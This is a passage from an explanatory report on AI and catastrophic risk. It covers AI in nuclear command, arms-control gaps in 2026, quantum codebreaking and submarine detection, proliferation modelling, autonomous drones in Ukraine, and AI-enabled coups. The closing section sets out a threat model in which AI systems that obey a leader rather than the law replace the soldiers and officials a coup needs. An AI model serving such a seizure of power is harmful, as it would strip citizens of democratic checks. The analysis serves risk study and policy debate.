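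Kimball presented these ideas in July 2026 at a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), also called the Rome Declaration, says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, and for reviews of how unauthorised people or AI could manipulate nuclear forces.

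Such a treaty would have to define "reckless" before any government could sign it. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value depends on governments turning it into rules.

A physical gap between warning systems and launch controls would stop a faulty program from firing missiles, but a person could still fire them on the program's advice. The satellites that gave Petrov a false alarm could not launch missiles either, and the danger was that people would act on the warning. Kimball's proposed ban on AI-generated targets would address part of this problem, since leaders could not choose a nuclear target from an algorithm's list.

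The declaration addresses automation bias more directly when it calls for more decision time. It asks nuclear powers to lower alert levels and to abandon launch on warning, the practice of firing after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. Leaders who did not have to decide within minutes could wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning, question an AI's assessment or call the other side. This would help even if nobody could agree on what counts as human control. But a government will be reluctant to wait if it fears that a first strike could destroy its missiles and submarines.

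## Whether AI and quantum technology could expose nuclear forces and secrets

A government can safely wait out a doubtful warning of attack only if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a real one. For decades, governments have ensured this mainly by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers on land. Some analysts fear that AI and quantum technology will make it easier to find these weapons and read the secrets about them. Such fears are harder to calm now that no treaty limits the two largest arsenals.

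### The nuclear balance in late 2026

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were mostly retired and awaiting dismantling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

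| Country | Warheads in military stockpile (estimates) |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

These are all SIPRI estimates. The Indian and North Korean figures come from Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026) and DW. The figures for the United States, France, Britain, Pakistan and Israel are a year older, but together with the newer ones they add up to the 2026 total.

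Stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year. Russia accounted for about 90 of these, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate based on new information, and China for about 20. The world total, including retired warheads, is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones, at a slower pace each year.

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated, but Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal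 to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue.

Nothing has replaced New START. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that the three countries made the same declaration with Britain and France in 2022, and that the five have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept a cap while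 its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the US and Russia.

Russia had already suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the two countries stopped exchanging official data on their deployed weapons that year. Now that the treaty has expired, neither is obliged to resume. Each government therefore has to rely more on its own intelligence, which leaves more room for worst-case guesses about what the other is building.

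### Why weapons that an enemy can find are dangerous

Well-hidden nuclear weapons give both sides less reason to strike first. Suppose a government puts its losses at 100 if an enemy strikes first. If the enemy's weapons are well hidden, the government would still lose 95 to retaliation after striking first itself, so it would gain by doing so only if it were more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If it could find and destroy most of the enemy's weapons, reducing its loss from retaliation to 40, it would gain by striking first whenever it was more than 40 per cent sure of an attack.

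The enemy can make the same calculation, and it also has a reason to strike early, since it may lose its exposed weapons if it waits. Each side's fear therefore makes the other more likely to attack, even if neither wanted a war. Leaders do not decide on nuclear war by comparing two numbers, and most would recoil from a loss of 40 as much as from one of 95. But the pressure to strike first grows as the weapons become easier to find.

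LawAI, a research institute, concludes from this that the winner of the race to build advanced AI will not rule the world if such AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, because the losers can still retaliate. If AI undermines deterrence, LawAI argues, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

### What a quantum computer could break

People often confuse quantum computers with quantum sensors. A quantum computer could decode messages, while a quantum sensor measures things such as magnetic fields very precisely and might help to find a submarine.

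Quantum computers threaten public-key encryption, which lets two parties who have never met exchange secrets. In RSA, the best-known version, the recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use that number to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the primes. Ordinary computers cannot recover the primes from a large enough number in any useful time.

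In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could do it, by looking for a repeating pattern. The number 15 is small enough to show the idea:

1. Take the powers of 7 (7, 49, 343, 2,401 and so on) and divide each by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat.
2. The pattern has a length of four, so go halfway along it, to the second remainder, which is 4.
3. Subtract one and add one. This gives 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15.

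If the number is hundreds of digits long, the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a combination of all the powers at once, arranged so that wrong answers cancel out and the length of the pattern remains. The same method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other common type.

A quantum computer would do much less damage to the older kind of encryption, in which both sides already share a secret key. Armed forces can deliver such keys by hand, so a quantum computer would not give anyone control of another country's missiles, though it might reveal a great deal about them.

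Nobody has built a quantum computer big enough to break a standard RSA key. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. The largest general-purpose machines that companies had announced by then had a little over 1,000 qubits. The qubits would also have to make fewer errors than most do now and keep working together for days. But better methods alone reduced the estimate twentyfold in six years, so the gap can close through improvements in methods as well as hardware.

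### Secrets that spies can store

An intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and decode them when a suitable quantum computer becomes available, a practice that specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca's test for whether this matters adds the years a secret must stay secret to the years it will take to replace the old encryption. If the total is longer than the time until such a computer exists, some secrets will come out too early.

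Suppose messages about a submarine's design must stay secret for 25 years after they are sent, replacing their encryption takes 10 years, and a quantum computer able to break that encryption is 15 years away. Messages sent today would become readable 10 years too early, and those sent just before the encryption was replaced would become readable 20 years too early.

The remedy is encryption based on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The American standards institute NIST published its first three standards for it in August 2024, and its draft timetable would end the use of the vulnerable methods by 2035. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through the internet company Cloudflare used the new kind of key exchange. Old equipment in weapons, satellites and power stations is much harder to change, and switching cannot protect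 messages that somebody has already recorded under the old methods.

The new codes could also have weaknesses, and AI can find these without a quantum computer. In July 2026 Anthropic's "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" described an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before a Claude model working with one researcher found a way to effectively halve the strength of its keys, and its designers withdrew the scheme.

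Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack exposed no secrets, and the review was meant to find such flaws before adoption. But governments have spent years preparing for a code-breaking quantum computer that does not yet exist, and an AI system's discovery of this flaw suggests that AI could threaten codes sooner. An intelligence service that found a similar flaw in a code already in use would have good reason to keep it secret.

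### Whether quantum sensors could find submarines

A submarine's large mass of metal slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have carried magnetic detectors to look for this distortion since the Second World War. These detectors work only at short range, usually within about a kilometre. Quantum magnetometers, which detect the effect of a magnetic field on atoms or on superconducting circuits, can be much more sensitive.

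Making a detector more sensitive adds little to its range, because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. To detect it from ten times as far away, a detector would have to be a thousand times as sensitive. Ocean waves, seabed rocks and solar storms also disturb the magnetic field, and a more sensitive detector picks up more of this noise.

Quantum sensors can also measure gravity, but a submerged submarine weighs almost exactly as much as the water it displaces, so from far away its gravitational pull is nearly the same as that water's would be.

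Even with a very good sensor, an aircraft would have to search an enormous area. If it could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away on either side and flew at 300 kilometres an hour, it would cover 3,000 square kilometres an hour. It would need two weeks to search a patrol area of a million square kilometres, and in that time a submarine moving at a brisk walking pace could travel well over 1,000 kilometres. A first strike would require finding and tracking every missile submarine at the same time.

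Public tests are a long way from showing that quantum sensors can find a submarine trying to hide in the open ocean. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported that they had towed a quantum magnetometer beneath a drone and mapped the magnetic field over a small patch of coastal water, which is a real advance in surveying. Navies keep their best results secret, so outsiders could be underestimating the state of the art, but even secret sensors are limited by how quickly a magnetic field weakens with distance.

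Quantum sensors could also help submarines stay hidden by letting them navigate for longer without coming near the surface to pick up satellite signals, which is one of the times they are easiest to detect.

### AI and mobile missiles

Mobile missile launchers on land are probably easier to find. Satellites already photograph roads, garages and bases, and radar satellites can do so through cloud and at night, but analysts cannot look at everything in time. AI can compare huge numbers of images, combine them with intercepted signals, and predict where a launcher is likely to go next.

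*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an experimental American effort in the 1980s to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans. Modern AI is far better suited to such work, but no government has publicly shown that it can track all of a rival's launchers.

A country could still retaliate if its enemy found most of its missile launchers. Suppose it has 100 launchers, and the enemy has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. If the chance were 99 per cent, there would still be a 63 per cent probability that at least one survived, and a single missile can carry several warheads. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. That assumption could fail if the enemy used AI to break into the network that carries the launchers'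 movement orders, because it might then find them all at once.

### Fearon's case for countermeasures

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures countries could use against attempts to find their weapons or shoot down their missiles.

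A country can make its launchers harder to find by moving them more often, keeping them in tunnels, building decoys or jamming the satellites used to find them. Most of these measures are simpler than the systems they would have to defeat. The attacker must also find nearly all of the weapons, because the defender needs only a few left to retaliate, and the attacker cannot rehearse against the real target.

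Russia's experience in 2025 gives Fearon some support. That June, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, according to Wilfred Wan in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). Russia spread many of its bombers among other bases that year. Kristensen and Korda put its long-range bomber fleet at about 60 at the end of the year, compared with 67 before. The attack therefore did not come close to disarming Russia, which also has most of its long-range warheads on missiles. Wan still thinks the result could have been catastrophic if Moscow had mistaken the attack for a Western attempt to cripple its nuclear forces.

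During the fighting of May 2025, India also struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. These two cases suggest that governments can absorb some damage to their nuclear forces without panicking. But neither of the attacked countries had reason to think it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

### When a false belief is enough

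The reply to Fearon is that a government acts on what it believes. Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a first strike may be unjustified, but say these could still make states quick to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis. Similarly, Geist and Lohn argue that a state that can track its rival's launchers may have no plan to attack them, but the rival cannot be sure of that.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks AI makes such mistakes more likely because it could change the balance of power within weeks or months, leaving little time to check whether a fear was justified. The superpowers had decades to work out how to live with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a preventive war of the kind Katzke and Futerman fear is most plausible if the rival cannot convincingly promise not to use its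 AI for domination.

A deliberate attack still seems the least likely response to such fears. A country that thinks its weapons are vulnerable can usually do something less desperate, such as building more of them, hiding them better or preparing to launch them faster. China may be an example. It has traditionally stored its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate it may now have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, and the US Defense Department says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. China is also developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think the purpose is to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

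Fearon's countermeasures can therefore work and still leave the world less safe. If more countries rely on launch on warning to save missiles in known silos, a false alarm like the one Petrov dealt with becomes more dangerous. Tunnels, decoys and submarines do not have this drawback, so it matters which countermeasures a government chooses.

### Hiding a weapons programme

AI could also help a country hide a new nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled the competition between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. The first group includes 3D printing, simulation software and AI that can stand in for scarce experts. The second includes satellites, environmental sampling and software that spots suspicious purchases.

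The hiders start with a score of 20, which can never go above 120, and the detectors start with 50. If the detectors are ten points ahead, they have a 98 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme. If they are ten points behind, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, and it never drops below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume that ten technically advanced countries each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which works out to about one new programme every 20 years.

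The hiders improve steadily because companies keep selling better general-purpose tools, while the detectors improve in jumps because governments tend to act only after a scandal. In the ordinary case, the detectors gain 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. In a "moonshot", a large and early investment in detection, they gain 12 points in year 1 and 10 in each of years 3 and 6, and their instruments also become more discriminating.

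The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. The dates when the hiders overtake the detectors follow from the model's formulas.

| Initial doubling time of hiding tools | Ordinary detection: hiders overtake | Chance | Moonshot: hiders overtake | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Year 6.3 | 16% | Year 10.3 | 0.3% |
| 25 months | Year 4.4 | 23% | Year 7.2 | 12% |
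| 7 months | Year 1.1 | 33% | Year 1.4 | 32% |

The result depends mostly on how long the hiders are ahead. During that time, about 90 per cent of secret programmes escape detection, or 0.045 programmes a year. With slow AI progress and ordinary detection, the hiders lead for 3.7 of the ten years, which gives an expected total of about 0.17 undetected programmes and a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

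The moonshot fails against the fastest progress because it delays the hiders' lead by only about four months. Its near-perfect result against slow progress depends on the simulation ending after a decade. The hiders take the lead about four months later, so a longer simulation would have shown the risk returning.

Allison and Herzog then assume that more countries will attempt a secret programme when the hiders are far enough ahead, and that the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold. With the fastest progress, the chance of an undetected programme rises from 33 to 76 per cent, and the moonshot lowers it only to 59. They conclude that in such a world, restricting the technology or giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb would be more useful than continuing to improve the detectors.

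Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of organising the problem, not as a forecast. Its weakest assumption is how quickly the hiders improve. The seven-month doubling time comes from the growth of certain AI capabilities. Nobody has shown that the ability to conceal a uranium enrichment plant grows at the same rate, and the plant still needs buildings, electricity and uranium. Alexander Montgomery, whose work Allison and Herzog discuss, expects states to have trouble fitting new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often did in the past. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is different because many people already know how to use it.

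The model also gives inspectors only one chance to find each programme, although a real programme takes years. If they had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, they would have a 41 per cent chance over five years. This matters most in the most pessimistic scenarios, where that minimum chance of detection is almost the only thing limiting the risk.

Better detection carries a risk that the model does not include. Satellites and software that can find a hidden enrichment plant may also help to find hidden missile launchers. The same tools that discourage one country from building its first bomb could therefore make another fear for the weapons it already has. On-site inspections do not create this problem when the host consents to them, which is a reason to prefer them where possible.

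### How much quantum computing adds

In the terms of the combined argument, quantum computing is at most a risk factor, not one of the great dangers itself. It kills nobody directly, and breaking a code leads to a catastrophe only through something else, such as a war that better intelligence made tempting. It could even calm a crisis, if a government read its rival's messages and learned that no attack was coming.

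Quantum codebreaking would probably do the most harm if it came as a surprise. A government that discovered a rival had been reading its military traffic for years might doubt whether its submarines were still hidden, and might put its other forces on higher alert. A quantum sensor that could find submarines would be worse, because it would directly threaten the ability to retaliate, but the physics makes such a sensor much less likely than codebreaking. AI is the more serious concern for now, because it can make better use of existing sensors and has already found a weakness in a code designed to withstand quantum computers.

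Countries can address this danger without threatening anyone, which isn't true of many dangers in an arms race. A country that replaces its codes in time protects its future messages, no matter who builds the first large quantum computer.

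## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

Governments hide much of what they do with AI and nuclear weapons, but the race to build military drones in Ukraine is unusually visible. Both sides publish videos of their attacks, and new equipment reaches the front within weeks. The war shows how an arms race can push armies to let machines make more decisions, and how far that process has gone.

### Millions of drones a year

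The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through a headset showing live video from its camera. Just Security puts the price at $300 to $400. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), FPV drones came into use in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells. Its output has grown enormously since then:

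| Year | Drones of all types | FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no reliable figure | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | no reliable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 3 million |
| 2026 | 5 to 10 million | up to 8 or 9 million |

The totals up to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The FPV figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Just Security. The 2024 figure is derived from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025), which reported that deliveries to the army had grown nearly two and a half times in a year.

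Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 conflict. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 10 million drones a year, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Independent analysts cited by TechRadar expected only 5 or 6 million, while RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone. Officials who want foreign money for their factories have a reason to give high numbers, and they sometimes quote capacity rather than actual output. But even the lowest estimate is more than six times the output of 2023.

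Russia is building drones on a similar scale. President Vladimir Putin said in 2025 that the country had produced more than 1.5 million in 2024. Each side also builds drones to destroy the other's. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and in February interceptors accounted for 70 per cent of the long-range Shahed drones shot down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. Designs change quickly. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 413 new drone systems in the first half of 2026, over 30 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026).

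### How jamming led to autonomy

An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link with its pilot. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video feed or control of the drone. Manufacturers responded by moving drones to other frequencies and letting them switch between frequencies, and the other side built jammers that covered more of the spectrum. Early in 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a defence institute in London, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming among the main reasons.

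In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine followed. Radio jammers cannot block signals sent through the cable. But the cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag on trees. Both armies now hang nets over roads to catch drones they cannot jam.

The other response to jamming was to let the drone finish the attack alone. The last few hundred metres are the hardest part of the flight, because the jammer is often mounted on the target vehicle and because hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone flying towards it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20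 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An attack that had needed eight or nine drones would then need one or two. Bondar relied heavily on interviews with Ukrainians involved in the work, and developers tend to be optimistic about their own products, so the figures may be too high. Even half the reported improvement, however, would give an army a strong reason to adopt the technology.

Enemy jamming kept cutting the link between pilots and their drones, and this was enough to make an army give up some human control, even if nobody believed that autonomous weapons were a good idea in general. The outcome was not inevitable, because fibre-optic drones defeat jamming and leave the pilot in control until impact.

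### What the drones decide

Most of the drones in Ukraine do not choose their own targets, so they are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. In Just Security's 2026 account, a single operator guides each FPV drone to its target. Terminal guidance does not make a drone autonomous in this sense either, because a person has already chosen what to hit, although the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view after the link has failed. News reports nevertheless often describe all these drones as autonomous. For example, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) refers to the "growing deployment of autonomous weapons" and then mostly describes drone attacks in general.

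Coordination between drones is also partly automatic. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones at a time. People picked the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Larger swarms were still under development in 2026. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that Britain signed a deal that year for access to Ukrainian battlefield data to develop such swarms.

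Some drones may already choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had found and attacked targets without a human decision on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for targets and choose among them by itself. Both claims may be exaggerated, since Saker was describing its own product and the intelligence service was describing an enemy's, and video of an explosion does not show who chose the target. By late 2026 autonomous navigation and final approach are well established, but humans still usually choose the target, with exceptions that outsiders cannot count.

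The decision to attack, now made by a human, may be the next step to be automated. A country that makes millions of drones will run short of trained pilots, and a drone deep in a jammed area cannot receive an operator's approval. Fully autonomous attack makes the most sense where there are few civilians, as along much of the front, but the same software would also run on a drone over a city.

### Whether swarms could be weapons of mass destruction

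Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can use as many unsupervised weapons as it can afford. A few people might be enough to launch a thousand autonomous drones, while a thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers. Unlike nuclear weapons, the drones could also select victims by face, uniform or apparent ethnicity and leave buildings standing. A government planning a massacre might find that attractive, especially since it would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse the order.

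Ukraine's statistics allow a rough estimate of how many drones such an attack would take. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports an official claim that drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers. The army received about 3 million FPV drones that year, which is roughly 12 or 13 per casualty. If half of the casualties died, which is a guess, that is about 25 drones per death.

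Unprotected civilians would be easier to kill than soldiers, who are armed, dispersed and dug in, so the right-hand column below is based on 2 drones per death. Both columns are based on production of 10 million drones a year at $1,000 each. That is over twice the price of a piloted drone, to allow for the extra computing.

| | 25 drones per death | 2 drones per death |
|---|---|---|
| To kill 100,000 people | 2.5 million drones, $2.5 billion, 3 months' production | 200,000 drones, $200 million, 1 week's production |
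| To kill 100 million people | 2.5 billion drones, $2.5 trillion, 250 years' production | 200 million drones, $200 billion, 20 years' production |

On these assumptions, a state with a drone industry could afford to kill as many people with drones as a nuclear attack on a city would. Killing 100 million people would strain the largest economies even in the easier case, and causing human extinction would be impossible.

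Even the smaller attack is harder than the table suggests. Small drones have a range of tens of kilometres at most, so somebody would have to bring them close to the victims. Autonomous drones don't need pilots, but people still have to unpack and launch them. If one person could launch 100 in a day, releasing 200,000 in a day would take 2,000 people, far too many for most terrorist groups to organise in secret. Such a group would also have to buy huge numbers of motors, batteries and chips without anyone noticing.

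Defences would also improve during an attack. People can go indoors, and nets, guns and interceptors all work against drones that cannot be jammed. The assumption of 2 drones per death would probably fail within hours, once the victims understood what was happening. A contagious virus or a mirror bacterium multiplies, but a drone can be used only once and kills at most a few people, so killing ten times as many people would take about ten times as many drones.

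Killing on this scale has happened before. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. Drones might reduce the number of people who have to agree to a massacre and let attackers choose their victims more precisely. That makes swarms a serious danger to particular groups and cities, but unlikely to be an existential risk in themselves.

### Fast machines and nuclear bases

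Drones could contribute more directly to a catastrophe by starting or widening a war between nuclear powers. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls one version of this a "flash war". The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down about 9 per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds.

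Something similar could happen if two countries' autonomous drones or ships patrolled close to each other. One side's machine might misclassify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, the other side's machines would return fire, and dozens might be destroyed before any officer understood why. Nobody could halt the fighting the way a stock exchange can halt trading. In a war game that RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

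The war in Ukraine is poor evidence for or against the idea of a flash war, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they began using autonomous drones. A flash war would matter most between countries at peace, such as the United States and China near Taiwan. Leaders would still have to decide what to do after the first exchange. They might accept that it was a malfunction, and losing unmanned machines is easier to forgive than losing a crew. The danger is greater if the machines sink a crewed ship, or if the other side does not believe the attack was accidental.

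Cheap drones can also reach nuclear forces, as Ukraine demonstrated on 1 June 2025 with Operation Spiderweb. Its security service had spent 18 months preparing the operation, in which it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins carried by trucks. When the trucks were near the target air bases, the cabin roofs opened and the drones flew out. Launching so close to the targets allowed drones with limited range to reach a base in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

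The damage is disputed. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed. Kristensen and Korda recorded a modest fall in Russia's long-range bomber fleet, which fits the lower estimate better. Even if each drone had cost $5,000, all 117 would have cost less than $600,000, a tiny fraction of the price of one strategic bomber.

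The operation needed very little autonomy. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, and the security service said software took over only for some drones that lost their signal. An attacker with better software could manage with far fewer people, but remotely piloted drones have already damaged part of a nuclear force.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to an attack on military facilities if the attack would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia instead responded with a large conventional attack on Ukrainian cities. It had good reasons for restraint, since most of its nuclear weapons were untouched and Ukraine, which has none, immediately claimed responsibility.

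In a crisis between nuclear powers, a government might mistake a similar attack by drones of unknown origin for the start of a first strike. This is a more plausible route to mass death than a giant drone swarm, because the deaths would come from nuclear weapons. The attacker might be a third country or even a well-organised group, since the equipment is cheap and widely sold. Governments can reduce this risk without threatening anyone by sheltering aircraft and covering them with nets.

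### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

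The treaty's review conference met in Geneva two months later and ended on 21 November without starting negotiations on a ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members told their group of experts to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Deen quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who said the conference had chosen the word "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted.

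About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while supporters of a treaty reply that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

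The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and large majorities have supported those on autonomous weapons. When its disarmament committee approved the first in November 2023, 164 states voted in favour and 5, including Russia and India, voted against. China and Israel were among the 8 that abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The Assembly adopted another by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support in 2026. The resolutions are not legally binding, and the few states that resist them include several of the largest arms producers.

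Even an agreed ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. The same drone can be piloted or autonomous depending on its software, which its owner can change after an inspection. The rules would also have to distinguish weapons that target people from the guns that some navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people, which campaigners want, would at least be easier to define than a ban on all autonomy.

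Rauf expects the countries most committed to binding rules to consider negotiating elsewhere if the next two years produce nothing. That approach produced the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which neither Russia nor the United States joined. Supporters credit both with making the weapons less acceptable even among countries outside the treaties. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, because the countries most afraid of a war would be the most reluctant to give up such weapons.

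## How AI could help a small group seize a democracy

Seizing a country by force usually requires many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, so that a handful of people, or even one, could take over an established democracy. If they are right, AI could break the democratic checks that are supposed to keep technology safe.

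### Coups that failed because people refused

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag out the members and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police did their duties half-heartedly.

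Officials can also defeat a coup. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. Workers went on a general strike, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

Soldiers do not reliably stop coups by refusing to take part. *Global Instances of Coups* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, though very few of the attempts took place in rich, established democracies. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains why a small force can win. Officers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters who make victory look certain, for example by capturing a broadcasting station, may not have to fight.

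But even a small force has to recruit people, and any of them might report the plot. If each recruit had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, a plan that needed 20 people would stay secret about 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for a plan that needed three.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Machines could do the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state might equip the armed forces with robots, drones and AI planners that obey the leader rather than the law. Davidson and colleagues think automating part of an army could be enough to seize power, since small forces have carried out coups when nobody else intervened. AI could also keep ministries and banks running through a strike like the one in Berlin.

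AI is closer to replacing office workers than soldiers. AI agents already do some office work, but no army has robots that could clear a parliament building by themselves, and in Ukraine people still choose most of the targets.

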